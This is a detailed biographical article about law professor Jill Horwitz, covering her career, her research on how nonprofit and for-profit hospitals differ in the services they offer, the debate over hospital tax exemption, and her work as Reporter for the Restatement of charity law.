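# Jill Horwitz: Scholar of Nonprofit and Health Law

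## Who is Jill Horwitz, and what was she trained to do?

Jill R. Horwitz is an American professor of law who studies charities and the ownership of hospitals. She holds a chair at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law in Chicago and is also a professor of emergency medicine at the university's medical school. She led the research and drafting of the American Law Institute's first Restatement of the law of charitable nonprofits, a systematic account that courts may follow but need not. She has also commented in the news on hospitals, health insurance and, more recently, OpenAI, the artificial intelligence company that began as a charity.

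UCLA, where Horwitz taught for thirteen years, lists her among the signatories of an amicus brief (advice to a court from people who are not parties to the case) that the Supreme Court cited three times when it upheld the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In September 2025 she testified about nonprofit hospitals and their tax exemption before a subcommittee of the House Committee on Ways and Means. In *Testimony of Jill R. Horwitz* (2025), she said she had begun researching hospital ownership almost thirty years earlier, which puts the start of that work in her student years at Harvard.

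### Education and early work

Horwitz earned a BA in history, with honours, at Northwestern in 1988. She then earned three degrees at Harvard: a master's in public policy in 1994, a JD (the American professional law degree) in 1997 and a PhD in health policy in 2002. These dates come from her UCLA School of Law faculty profile, *Jill R. Horwitz*. From 1997 to 1998 she clerked for Judge Norman Stahl of the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and most of New England. Clerks research cases and usually help draft opinions, so the job gives a young lawyer a close view of how courts reach and justify their decisions.

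The three graduate degrees teach different skills. Law students learn to use statutes, earlier decisions and documents such as a corporation's charter to find the rule that governs a set of facts. Students of public policy learn enough economics and statistics to judge whether a government programme is worth its cost. A doctorate in health policy requires original research, often with large sets of data, and much of the difficulty is in making fair comparisons. A big city hospital and a small suburban one, for example, differ in so many ways that comparing them directly shows little about the effect of ownership.

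When people debate whether nonprofit hospitals should be exempt from tax, a lawyer can explain what a hospital must do to qualify and what would happen if it lost the exemption. But whether exempt hospitals treat patients differently has to be measured, because reading cases can't settle it.

Before she finished her doctorate, Horwitz was already studying hospitals that convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. In 1998 she wrote one working paper on how states oversee these hospitals and another, with the economist David Cutler, on why hospitals convert and what happens when they do. The same issue later drew her to OpenAI. Her training as a historian also shows in her publications. UCLA School of Law's bibliography of her work includes a 2009 article on *Piers Plowman*, Anthony Trollope and charities law, and a 2010 essay on the origins of charitable immunity, the old doctrine that protected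 charities from lawsuits over injuries.

A recent project draws on both her legal and statistical training. Malpractice law rests partly on the idea that the threat of a lawsuit makes carers more careful, but this is hard to test while the threat stays constant. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many states gave nursing homes immunity from suits over harm to residents. Northwestern Pritzker School of Law describes a 2026 article in which Horwitz and seven co-authors treat that change as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that sorts people or places much as an experimenter would. They examine whether immunity was associated with a change in staffing.

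Someone first has to read the state laws and orders to determine which homes each one covered and from what date. Otherwise, the statistics will compare the wrong groups. Horwitz and four colleagues wrote a 2018 working paper on poor data in research on another kind of state law, the programmes that monitor opioid prescriptions. Even with the dates right, the design has a familiar weakness, because states that granted immunity may have differed from the others in ways that also affected staffing, such as how badly the virus hit them.

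Scholars with both a JD and a PhD were less common when Horwitz took her first teaching post in 2003 than they are now. People with PhDs made up 5% of American law faculties by 1988, according to LoPucki, who studied law school hiring; between 2011 and 2015, 21% of new tenure-track hires held both degrees. At Horwitz's present school, Northwestern Pritzker School of Law, more than half the faculty hold doctorates in fields other than law, the school reported in September 2026.

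### Michigan, UCLA and Northwestern

Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's faculty profile, *Jill Horwitz*, has the fullest record of her appointments, with dates. She joined the University of Michigan Law School as an assistant professor in 2003 and became a full professor in 2008. In 2009 and 2010 she held the Louis and Myrtle Moskowitz research chair in business and law. From 2010 to 2012 she was also a professor "by courtesy" in Michigan's schools of public health and public policy, meaning that she was affiliated with them while her main job remained at the law school. She also co-directed the law school's programme in law and economics.

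Horwitz moved to UCLA School of Law in 2012 as a professor of law and was the David Sanders Professor of Law and Medicine from 2020 to 2025. She added a courtesy post in public affairs in 2017 and was vice dean for faculty and intellectual life from 2019 to 2021.

In 2021 the law school founded its Program on Philanthropy and Nonprofits under her direction. According to UCLA School of Law's *Jill Horwitz receives ABA’s Outstanding Nonprofit Lawyer Award* (2023), the school started it then because tens of trillions of dollars will pass to younger relatives, established nonprofits and family foundations as the baby boom generation dies. The programme is now the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Horwitz keeps the title of founding faculty director, and UCLA lists her as professor emerita.

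When *Outstanding New Hires at Northwestern Pritzker Law* announced her appointment, Horwitz was both the Sanders professor at UCLA and the Jack N. Pritzker Visiting Professor at Northwestern, a visiting post that the dated list places in 2025. She joined Northwestern's law and medical faculties for the 2025–26 academic year. Her chair there appears under two names. Northwestern and the American Law Institute's *Jill R. Horwitz* use "Trobman Innovation Professor of Law", while UCLA and Horwitz's own testimony use "Trobman Family Innovation Professor".

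Horwitz also has an adjunct post in economics at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, and she is a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The Bureau is a private organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose working papers are a main channel for new economic research in the United States. She is also a member of the Massachusetts bar and an elected member of the American Law Institute. She has taught torts (the law of civil wrongs, including malpractice), health law and nonprofit law, as well as seminars on subjects including governance and health care reform.

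### What makes an organisation a charity

Most of what Horwitz writes about charities depends on a few rules, which a nonprofit community hospital can illustrate. Suppose the hospital takes in $100 million in a year and spends $97 million. The $3 million surplus is legal. A hospital company with shareholders could pay that money out as a dividend. The nonprofit may spend it on a psychiatric ward, repay a loan or save it for a bad year, and it may pay its doctors and managers reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute profits to its founders, its directors or anyone else. Economists call this ban the nondistribution constraint. Fisman and Hubbard (2003), in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments*, treat it as the defining characteristic of a nonprofit and note that theories of the sector generally do the same.

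Many nonprofits, such as trade associations and social clubs, are not charities, though they may operate under the same ban on distributing profits. A charitable nonprofit is formed for purposes the law counts as charitable, including relieving poverty, advancing education and promoting health. Its founding documents set out its particular charitable purpose, which its directors must pursue. Horwitz sees the breadth of the legal category as a strength because it lets charities take up new ideas as social needs change.

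Owning a business normally combines a right to choose who runs it with a right to whatever money remains after the bills are paid. The hospital has no owners because nobody has the second right in a charity. The directors control the hospital but have no claim on its money, and the donors have given their money away. If the board sells a building, the proceeds must stay in charitable use, and if the hospital closes, so must anything left after it has paid its creditors. Lawyers call everything under this commitment charitable assets. The sums are large in American medicine. About 58% of the country's roughly 5,000 community hospitals are nonprofit, and they account for almost 70% of admissions, according to the 2023 figures that Horwitz gave Congress.

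Horwitz explains in *Use of Restricted Assets During a Crisis* (2023) that a charity's board can change its activities as long as they serve the same purpose, and that the interpretation of a purpose often evolves. Changing the purpose itself requires a legal procedure, which may be difficult.

Donors can impose tighter limits. If someone gives the hospital $10 million on condition that it invest the money and use the returns to train nurses, the gift is an endowment, and the board cannot lift the condition on its own. Boards sometimes also use the word for surplus cash they set aside, but no outsider restricted that money, so the law does not treat it as an endowment.

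Scholars disagree about whether such limits should survive an emergency. During the pandemic, students asked universities to spend endowment money on lower tuition and on pay, and some charities wanted to use their endowments to escape insolvency. Regulators mostly refused. Horwitz cites several critics of perpetual restrictions, including the law professor Ray Madoff, who argues that they let the dead exert a costly control over the living. Horwitz accepts that perpetual purposes are deeply embedded in charity law, but defends them. She considers a charity's purposes to be promises to the public, and writes that "Promises should be kept." Her four arguments concern the self-interest and present bias of the people who would relax a restriction, the danger of waste, the power of philanthropists, and fairness between generations.

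In *Is the Endowment for Us?* (2026), Horwitz argues that assets must remain with their purposes, even when that conflicts with the survival of the charity that holds them. On this view, the imaginary hospital could not decide by itself to use the nurse-training fund to meet its payroll, even to avoid bankruptcy. She allows exceptions for existential risks to charitable purposes or to the whole sector, and considers whether recent political targeting of universities and foundations poses such a risk. Her position is harder to accept in a town with only one hospital than where another hospital is ready to take over the fund and train the nurses.

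### What directors owe, and who checks

Directors of a charity are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act on the charity's behalf. Their duty of care requires them to read the accounts, ask questions and make informed decisions. Their duty of loyalty requires them to put the charity's interests ahead of their own, so a hospital director who owns a building firm cannot simply steer the contract for a new ward to that firm.

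Some writers, including the public policy scholar Elizabeth Schmidt, add a third duty of obedience to the mission and the law (Schmidt's guide for nonprofit leaders, summarised by UMass Amherst, 2025). Horwitz reaches much the same result with only two duties, because she holds that directors owe both care and loyalty to the charity's stated purposes.

This is the main difference from an ordinary company, whose directors can usually measure success by what shareholders gain. Horwitz and Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar and frequent co-author of hers, write in the abstract of *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, reprinted by LexBlog, that a fiduciary must act in good faith and in a way that he or she reasonably believes to be best for the charity in light of its purposes. They add that the duty is often simple in theory and much less so in practice, because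 a director may struggle to identify which charity, and which legal purposes, he or she must be loyal to. A director of the hospital might care a great deal about its staff, its patients and its largest donor, but owes the duty to the hospital and its purpose, and should weigh those people's interests only as far as they affect that purpose.

Shareholders who suspect a company's directors of breaching their duties can sue or sell their shares, but a charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries may be anyone who might fall ill in the county over the next fifty years. Most members of the public lack standing, the right to bring a particular claim in court. American law gives the main supervisory role to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate a charity and sue on the public's behalf to protect the charity's assets. Judges and scholars still disagree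 about who else should be able to sue, a debate described in *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector* (2016).

Much of this supervision happens outside court. In 2020 attorneys general in several states published guidance for charities short of money. The Massachusetts office suggested that charities look to new donations, government funds, relief grants and borrowing before seeking to change a restriction on an endowment.

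The power to demand transparency matters most when an organisation wants to hide its finances. Steward Health Care, a for-profit company with 31 hospitals in eight states, litigated for years to conceal its financial weakness and the sale of its hospitals' assets, and then went bankrupt. Horwitz told Congress that state officials had no legal power to demand transparency from Steward's owners, but would have had it if Steward had been a nonprofit. By the time the facts came out, it was too late to save some of the hospitals. An attorney general with that power would still have had to use it early enough.

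## Do nonprofit hospitals behave differently from for-profit ones?

American hospitals of every ownership type hire doctors and nurses trained at the same institutions and follow the same health regulations. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, is their largest single source of revenue and pays them under the same rules. But nonprofit hospitals, unlike for-profit ones, are exempt from various taxes, can receive tax-deductible donations and may have access to tax-exempt bonds, according to the notes for Health Affairs' *A Health Podyssey* (2022), a podcast on which Horwitz discussed her research. A study in the medical journal JAMA estimated that these advantages were worth $37.4 billion in 2021. The American Hospital Association released a very different estimate within days, according to STAT's *Two reports, two dramatically different views of nonprofit hospitals'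 tax breaks* (2024).

In return for its tax exemption, a nonprofit hospital has to show that it benefits a broad range of people in its community. Critics ask what the public gets for its money. Before Horwitz published her main studies, many economists had compared the costs, profits, billing and free care of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, and much of their work found few differences. If the two types behave alike, it is hard to explain why only one should pay tax.

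### Why she compares services

The amount of free care a hospital gives depends partly on where it is. The economists Edward Norton and Douglas Staiger found in 1994 that nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in similar locations gave similar amounts of free care, but that for-profits tended to locate where fewer people needed it. Turning away a patient who can't pay is also difficult and sometimes illegal, so hospitals with quite different aims may give about the same amount of free care.

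Researchers find large differences between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in the services they offer, but small ones in other areas. *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) suggests that this is because managers have more freedom over services, such as whether to open a heart unit or close a psychiatric one, and these choices largely determine which patients come. Austin Nichols, an economist, has worked with Horwitz on most of her later hospital studies.

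Horwitz compares dozens of services, grouped by whether they tend to make or lose money, because a single service reveals little about a hospital's motive. A hospital may have a heart unit because it seeks profit or just because it is big. To sort the services, she used published research, Medicare reports, the trade press and interviews with administrators and doctors. She wanted to know what managers believed about a service as well as what it earned, because managers act on their beliefs. The categories are relative, and in the 2022 edition of the classification, Horwitz, Nikpay and colleagues warn in *Research Note* that a service they label profitable may still lose money at many hospitals.

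### Heart surgery and psychiatric emergencies

Horwitz published her first large comparison, "Making Profits and Providing Care", in *Health Affairs* in 2005. Her companion working paper, *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (2005), gives the method and results in detail. She used the American Hospital Association's annual surveys from 1988 to 2000 to study more than thirty services at urban general hospitals. Her statistical model adjusted for each hospital's size, teaching status and region, and for the age, race, sex and income of people living within ten miles. She then used the model to predict how many hospitals would offer a service if all had the same type of owner and nothing else about them changed.

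Open-heart surgery was reliably profitable in those years. Most patients had Medicare, and the real price of a bypass operation for Medicare patients rose from about $29,200 in 1984 to $36,600 in 1994, while the cost of providing it stayed flat or fell.

Psychiatric emergency care tended to lose money. Many patients had no insurance or relied on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and a third of visits came from people with chronic conditions who returned repeatedly. Hospitals also had a legal reason to avoid offering the service. Federal law requires an emergency department to stabilise patients before transferring them, but only within its capabilities, so a hospital without psychiatric staff can transfer these patients sooner.

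| Predicted share of hospitals offering the service | For-profit | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-heart surgery, 1988–2000 average | 40.9% | 33.6% | 27.9% |
| Psychiatric emergency care, 1988–2000 average | 41% | 48% | 56% |
| Home health care, 1988 | 17.5% | 40.9% | 38.1% |
| Home health care, 1996 | 60.9% | 51.7% | 51.9% |

If 100 typical urban hospitals were all for-profit, about 41 would offer heart surgery and 41 would offer psychiatric emergency care. The numbers would be 34 and 48 if they were all nonprofit, and 28 and 56 if they were all government-owned. For-profits are the most likely to offer heart surgery, which makes money, and the least likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, which loses money, so a general preference for offering more services doesn't explain the difference.

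Home health care is the most persuasive case because its profitability changed. Medicare paid generously for it in the early 1990s, and the share of for-profits offering it more than tripled between 1988 and 1996. Congress cut the payments in 1997. By 2000 the share had fallen by 37.5 percentage points among for-profits, 7.7 points among nonprofits and 1.5 points among government hospitals. A fixed difference between the hospitals, such as the wealth of their neighbourhoods, would not easily explain why one type added the service so quickly and then dropped it.

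Horwitz also tested whether access to money could explain the results. For-profits can sell shares, while nonprofits can borrow tax-free and collect donations. If either advantage explained the differences, one type should consistently own more of the expensive machines. More for-profits than nonprofits had lithotripters, which break up kidney stones with shock waves (22% against 17%), but the gap for MRI scanners was small and not statistically significant. She concluded that hospital types differ mainly in their aims, with nonprofits somewhere between for-profit and government hospitals.

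Hospitals of every ownership type have mixed aims. For-profit hospitals still offer many services that lose money, partly because surgeons need the support of an emergency department and partly because a maternity ward can bring in the rest of the family as patients.

Some of the results are weaker than they appear in the table. Among smaller hospitals, the difference between nonprofits and for-profits in psychiatric emergency care was not statistically significant. Hospitals also reported their own services in the surveys, and for-profits were less likely to answer. In 2000, 26% of for-profits did not report whether they had emergency services, compared with about 14% of nonprofits. Horwitz filled some gaps using answers from neighbouring years and dropped hospitals with longer gaps.

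### How for-profit neighbours change a nonprofit

In an early case study of conversions at Wesley Medical Center and Denver's HealthOne system, Cutler and Horwitz found that nonprofit hospitals adopted the billing methods of for-profits in the same market. Horwitz and Nichols later tested for this kind of influence nationally in *Hospital ownership and medical services* (2009), published in the Journal of Health Economics.

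The earlier working-paper version, by Horwitz and Nichols, covers 45 services at urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2005. For each hospital, they calculated the for-profit share of the surrounding market, giving more weight to large and nearby competitors. They then compared hospitals in markets where the share was above 15% with those in markets where it was below 10%.

Where for-profits had the larger share, nonprofits were more likely to offer open-heart surgery (by 4.8 percentage points) and MRI (by 5.8 points). They were less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care (by 6.0 points) and HIV and AIDS treatment (by 5.9 points), a service insurers paid poorly for at the time. Government hospitals followed a similar but weaker pattern, and for-profits showed no systematic change.

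Horwitz and Nichols used these results to choose between theories of what nonprofit hospitals are trying to do. Suppose a nonprofit's managers want to provide as much care as they can without going broke. A for-profit opens nearby and attracts many of the well-insured heart patients. The nonprofit's old mix of services now loses money, so its managers have to add a profitable service or drop an unprofitable one. Managers who wanted to meet the needs of the whole area would instead expand psychiatric care to fill the gap their competitor had left. And if nonprofits sought profit just as for-profits do, but gave the surplus to doctors as pay and perks, the ownership of neighbouring hospitals shouldn't matter.

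The evidence fits managers who want to provide as much care as possible, though it does not rule out a mixture in which some nonprofits seek profit. In *Rural Hospital Ownership* (2011), Horwitz and Nichols found that neighbouring hospitals had the same influence outside the cities. So if a nonprofit hospital sells itself to a for-profit company, the psychiatric ward at the hospital across town may be at risk too. The result is a little awkward for defenders of nonprofit hospitals, because it means these hospitals behave less well under competition.

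### The 2022 update

Horwitz and Nichols returned to the question in "Hospital Service Offerings Still Differ Substantially by Ownership Type", published in Health Affairs in March 2022. They examined about 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019, a period that includes the Affordable Care Act. Healthcare Dive reported that for-profits were still much more likely to offer adult heart surgery and less likely to offer emergency psychiatry, addiction treatment, hospice and obstetric care. Horwitz and Nichols also found that for-profits opened emergency departments only when emergency care became more profitable.

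Horwitz quoted the paper's main averages in testimony to Congress. Nonprofit hospitals were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals were 9.0 points more likely. According to the testimony, nonprofits were also 4.2 points less likely than for-profits to offer profitable services, and government hospitals were 9.3 points less likely.

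The last two figures in the testimony, 4.2 and 9.3, probably measure how much weaker the preference for profitable services is at nonprofit and government hospitals, not how much less often they offer such services. According to a passage of the paper quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2022), all three types preferred profitable services to unprofitable ones, for-profits by 31.5%, nonprofits by 27.3% and government hospitals by 22.2%. The for-profit figure exceeds the other two by exactly 4.2 and 9.3. On that reading, nonprofits were about two points *more* likely than for-profits to offer a profitable service. This would fit a point in Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines than nonprofit*, that nonprofits were more likely to offer any given service because they are larger. The central finding holds either way, because for-profits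 have the strongest preference for profitable services.

For-profits did not lead in every profitable service, and profitable cardiac care grew faster at nonprofit and government hospitals over the period. Medical Economics noted that Horwitz and Nichols did not conclude that one type of hospital has a better mix of services than another.

### Is ownership the cause?

Hospital ownership is not randomly assigned. Horwitz can adjust for a hospital's size or the incomes of people living nearby because she has data on them, but she cannot adjust for differences that nobody measured. For example, for-profit companies might buy hospitals in places where local doctors already favour surgery.

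Comparing a hospital before and after it changes owners keeps the building and the town the same, but Horwitz decided against relying on this method because few hospitals convert and those that do are unusual. A hospital that is losing money is more likely to be sold and also more likely to stop investing in services, so a researcher could easily mistake the effects of financial trouble for the effects of new ownership.

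In other checks on her three main examples, the results largely held when she compared hospitals only with others in the same regional market. They also held when she matched hospitals whose measured characteristics made them about equally likely to have a given type of owner. The findings about neighbours are less secure. For-profit market shares change little from year to year, and Horwitz and Nichols found weak confirmation when they looked only at changes within each city. *Hospital Ownership Type and Service* adds support from a different method. It estimates the profits hospitals gave up by offering certain services, and indicates that nonprofits value services, relative to profit, much more than for-profits do.

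Even if ownership causes the differences in behavior, the reason could be the ban on distributing profits, state charity law, the tax exemption, the kind of people who choose to work at nonprofits, or a combination of these. The ban cannot be the whole explanation, because government hospitals don't distribute profits either, yet they behave differently from nonprofits. Horwitz and Nichols suspect that state laws on nonprofit status matter more than tax law.

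This suspicion complicates the case for the exemption. If state law makes a nonprofit keep its psychiatric ward open, the hospital might keep it open after losing the exemption, as long as it could afford to. In the abstract of *Why We Need the Independent Sector*, Horwitz makes no causal claims and says only that nonprofit hospitals' behaviour is consistent with what law and morality require. She still considers the findings a new justification for exempting the hospitals.

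### The argument over tax exemption

Many critics want nonprofit hospitals to earn their tax exemption by giving more free care and paying for more community programmes. Horwitz thinks this would backfire. In *Why Nonprofit Hospitals Can't Fix The Health Care Crisis* (2022), she argues that a hospital's charitable purpose is to promote health, and that hospitals are built to deliver sophisticated medicine. They have little expertise as insurers, and their expensive staff and buildings make them a poor way to provide social services.

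She also doubts that nonprofit hospitals have the money for more free care, since the average one has a negative operating margin, and she calls them "bad banks to rob". If the law forces managers to spend more on free care, she expects them to make up the difference by billing the government for profitable, less necessary treatment. They might also close services that poor patients need, as she and Nichols say hospitals did after the 2008 stock market crash.

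In their 2007 paper, however, Horwitz and Nichols calculated operating margins from patient care alone. This leaves out investment income, and some of the anger at nonprofit hospitals is about their investments. The 2008 example suggests that investment income was helping to pay for unprofitable services, which supports her warning but also means that some hospitals have more to spend than their operating margins show. Horwitz accepts that some nonprofits earn enormous profits and that some fail to tell eligible patients about financial help. She wants those problems fixed but considers them a distraction from price regulation, drug prices and administrative waste.

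States can also restrain the growth of profitable services through certificate-of-need laws, which require a hospital to get state approval before it buys certain equipment or opens certain facilities. Horwitz published an article with Nichols, Cutler and two others in 2025 on how these laws affect the quantity and quality of diagnostic imaging. She had classified imaging as highly profitable in 2005 and pointed out then that such laws could stop a hospital from investing even when it could borrow cheaply.

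Pressure on tax-exempt hospitals grew in 2024, when the Internal Revenue Service announced audits of 35 of them, according to *The State of Charity Care in the United States*. Horwitz's JAMA article *Threatening Nonprofit Hospital Tax Exemption* (February 2024) discusses how to regulate nonprofit hospitals so that they advance their charitable purposes without losing the exemption.

Horwitz made a broader case to the House Ways and Means oversight subcommittee on 16 September 2025, at a hearing titled "Virtue Signaling vs. Vital Services". In *Six Key Moments* (2025), the committee's Republican majority accused tax-exempt hospitals of spending on stadium naming rights, real estate, green energy and political activism. Horwitz replied that nonprofits run almost three-quarters of the country's teaching hospitals and that very few for-profits operate in the most rural areas. She also warned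 that a budget law passed that summer would cut Medicaid spending by roughly $911 billion over ten years, by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, and that nonprofit hospitals would bear much of the strain.

Horwitz told the subcommittee that if these hospitals have to sell, the buyers are likely to be private equity groups, which pursue profit more aggressively than the hospital companies in her studies. Her results may therefore understate what patients would lose. She asked Congress to strengthen nonprofit ownership.

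The most direct evidence against her position comes from David Hyman and Ge Bai, a Johns Hopkins accounting professor who testified at the same hearing. They compared what hospitals lose on Medicaid patients, whose insurance often pays less than their care costs. These losses came to 2.51% of expenses at nonprofits and 2.53% at for-profits. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *The Federal Tax Benefits for Nonprofit Hospitals* goes further, citing evidence that nonprofits provide fewer community benefits than for-profits. It estimates that the exemption will cost the federal government around $260 billion between 2025 and 2034. But the results depend on the measure. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that nonprofits provided significantly more uncompensated care proportionally. It also found that 54% of nurses at nonprofits called staffing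 unsafe, compared with 71% at for-profits.

Horwitz acknowledges that nonprofits and for-profits look alike on some financial measures, but argues that those measures miss a hospital's main job. Two hospitals can lose the same share of their budgets on Medicaid patients even though only one will treat a psychiatric emergency. This is a good reason to count services as well as free care. It doesn't establish that the tax exemption is worth its cost, because her studies measure which services hospitals offer, not their dollar value.

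Congress has so far focused on reporting requirements. Witnesses at the 2025 hearing called for stricter reporting of community spending, and in the summer of 2026 the Ways and Means Committee passed a hospital reporting bill along party lines (Devitt 2026, *Tax-exempt hospitals — 'hedge funds with hospital beds' — face more scrutiny under bill*). An analysis of 3,037 hospitals by the Lown Institute, a health care think tank, published that November, found that half of nonprofit hospitals receive more in tax breaks than they return in charity and community spending (Scheetz 2026, *Half of US nonprofit hospitals get more in tax breaks than they give back*).

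## What did she do as Reporter for the Restatement of charity law?

While she was at UCLA, Horwitz led the team that gathered the rules of state charity law into one book. These rules may affect how nonprofit hospitals behave, but they were unusually hard to look up. They come from trust law, corporation statutes, tax regulations, and common law (the law judges make by deciding cases) that goes back to England in the 1600s. Horwitz explained on The ALI Adviser, a website about the American Law Institute's projects, that anyone who hasn't worked in the field will struggle to draw on all these sources. The Institute's earlier Restatements of trusts touched on charities, but none covered them fully.

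### How the Institute makes a Restatement

The Institute is an independent organisation of judges, lawyers and law professors. Its Restatements break an area of law into short numbered rules. Under each rule, the Reporters add comments, invented cases that show how it works, and notes on the court decisions and statutes it is based on. Lawyers use Restatements to advise clients, and judges use them on questions they rarely see.

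UCLA Law's *‘Heroic’ journey* (2023), a profile of Horwitz, describes a Restatement as a statement of the law "at its best". State courts disagree with one another, so the Reporter has to choose among their approaches, which makes the job more active than its title suggests. A panel of expert advisers and a consultative group of members comment on the drafts. The drafts then go to the Council, the Institute's governing board, and then to a vote of the members at an annual meeting. Once the Council and the members have approved a draft, lawyers can cite it as the Institute's official position, even before the book comes out.

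### From Principles to Restatement

The Institute first planned a different kind of book, called Principles of the Law of Nonprofit Organizations. The Institute's Principles often recommend what the law should be, and address legislatures and organisations as well as courts. Evelyn Brody, a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, was a co-Reporter. Her *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts* (2004) mentions a first draft for the Council from October 2003. Her *Principles of the Law of Nonprofit Organizations* (2013) lists tentative drafts on governance, gifts and enforcement between 2007 and 2011, with another due in 2013.

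The Restatement that followed covers only charities. Marion Fremont-Smith of Harvard's Kennedy School, who had written a standard book on nonprofit governance, shared the job of Reporter with Horwitz from 2013 to 2017 and then stayed on as a consultant. Nancy McLaughlin, a University of Utah law professor, became Associate Reporter in 2017. Horwitz also created a UCLA seminar that taught students to draft precise legal rules, and the finished book contains sections they wrote.

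American Law Institute members approved the last tentative draft on 20 May 2019 (*Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations Is Approved*, 2019). The institute's catalogue page for the 670-page *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* and Horwitz's *Preface to the UCLA Symposium on the Restatement of the Law* (2023) both date the book to 2021, though some sources give 2020. The notes for Horwitz's February 2021 appearance on the Governing Health podcast called the book a new publication.

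UCLA held a symposium on the Restatement on 30 September and 1 October 2022. The American Bar Association gave Horwitz its Outstanding Nonprofit Lawyer Award the following year.

### Forming and governing a charity

Horwitz and her colleagues arranged the Restatement to follow a charity from its founding, through its operation, to its end. Founders can set up a charity as a corporation, a trust or an unincorporated association, and traditionally the choice affected which rules applied. The Restatement gives one set of rules for all of these forms as far as possible.

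Founders also have great freedom to choose a charity's purpose, as long as it benefits the public in a broad sense and is not illegal or against fundamental public policy. Two charities can have opposite goals, and the book's introduction, quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, treats this as a sign of success.

The governance chapter sets out the duties of loyalty and care. Section 2.01(b) applies them to board members, officers, and anyone else with similar powers. A charity's founding documents can modify these duties but can't cancel them.

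One of the cases in the Reporters' notes concerns Lifespan, a health system whose subsidiary was the only voting member of New England Medical Center, now Tufts Medical Center. The hospital had its own board, but Lifespan could control its finances, strategy and contracts through that subsidiary. In 2010 a federal court in Rhode Island held that Lifespan owed fiduciary duties to the hospital. Aprill and Horwitz, discussing the case, point out that a company and its subsidiary usually both exist to make a profit, but a charity and its subsidiary may have competing purposes. For example, closing a local hospital could serve the system's purpose but defeat the hospital's.

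### Changing a purpose or a restricted gift

Accountants and fundraisers often call money "unrestricted" if it came without conditions. Under section 4.01, however, no charity has fully unrestricted money, because all of a charity's assets must serve its overall purposes. A gift may also carry a specific restriction.

Section 4.03 deals with lifting a specific restriction on a gift. Sometimes the gift's own terms allow this, or the donor can consent. Some states let charities release restrictions on small, old funds without going to court. In California, for example, a charity can do this with an endowment fund that is over twenty years old and worth less than $100,000, if it gives the attorney general and the donor sixty days' notice and shows that the restriction has become unworkable or wasteful. Otherwise the charity needs a court order, and the state attorney general must be a party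 to the case.

The court has two tools. One is cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible", and the other is deviation.

| | Cy pres (section 3.02) | Deviation (section 3.03) |
|---|---|---|
| What the court can change | The purpose that the assets must serve | An administrative term, such as a rule on how to invest the money |
| Grounds | Carrying out the purpose is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful | Complying with the term is unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful; or the term impairs prudent management or investment; or the donor did not anticipate the circumstances |
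| Limit | The new purpose must reasonably approximate the old one | The change must further the existing purpose |

Directors sometimes have a duty to ask for cy pres. The Restatement gives the example of a small botanical garden, designed for small plants, whose endowment is larger than the garden can use. Its directors can't just let the money pile up.

The chapter on changes of purpose ends with dissolution, which follows the same principle. A closing charity's remaining assets usually pass to another charity that can serve the same purposes. During the pandemic, regulators advised some struggling charities to transfer their assets to others that could carry on the same work. Horwitz warns that a board might well breach its duties if it instead gave the assets to a charity with an unrelated purpose, however worthy.

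### A music school that wants to become a shelter

Suppose a charity's purpose is to teach music to the children of one town. It has $2 million in general funds and a $500,000 gift that a local violinist made on condition that it spend the money on violins. The board decides that the town needs a homeless shelter more than music lessons, and wants to spend all $2.5 million on a shelter.

The school can replace piano with drumming or teach online without asking anyone. But a shelter doesn't teach music, so the board can't spend even the general funds on it. If the board asks a court for cy pres, it has to show that teaching music to these children has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. Believing that a shelter would do more good is not enough. If most families had left the town, the board might succeed, but the court would then look for something close to the old purpose,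 so it would be more likely to approve music lessons in the next town than a shelter.

The violinist's gift is harder to redirect because it carries a second restriction. Suppose the board gives up on the shelter and only wants to buy cellos. It can use the general funds immediately, but to use the gift it needs a court order or, in a state that allows it, the violinist's consent. If the gift also required the school to buy from a local maker who has since retired, the board could ask for deviation from that term, since buying elsewhere would still provide violins.

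The board might try to amend the school's charter and raise new money for a shelter, but that would not settle what happens to the $2.5 million the school already has. Brody treated that question separately in her 2004 paper. Horwitz argues that a charity can't free its existing assets on its own. In the language of business, she writes, "charitable purposes—not charities—own the assets."

### Who can object

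The attorney general can object to the board's plan in court and sue if the board starts spending without permission. American states inherited this arrangement from England, where the Crown protected charitable trusts through its senior lawyer, the attorney general.

The Restatement's last chapter distinguishes four kinds of suit by private parties. They can sue the charity directly, sue on its behalf (a derivative suit, often against its own directors), sue to enforce a purpose or the terms of a gift, or sue to modify that purpose or those terms. For the last three, the chapter defines when a private party has a "special interest" that gives them standing. Courts have traditionally looked for a stake well beyond that of the general public.

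At the music school, a director who opposed the shelter could bring a derivative suit in most states. If the school had members, a large enough share of them could also bring one in some states. Whether the violinist could sue to enforce the gift depends on the state. A suit by the pupils would probably fail. The notes to section 6.03 discuss cases in which students sued to force universities to sell investments in particular countries or industries, and courts routinely dismissed the suits for lack of standing.

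This leaves a great deal to the attorney general, whose office may have few lawyers for charities. Attorneys general also tend to pursue self-dealing, which is easier to identify than a board's gradual drift from the charity's purpose. If the school's board began spending money on the shelter and no director objected, there might be nobody willing and able to stop it.

### How lawyers and scholars received it

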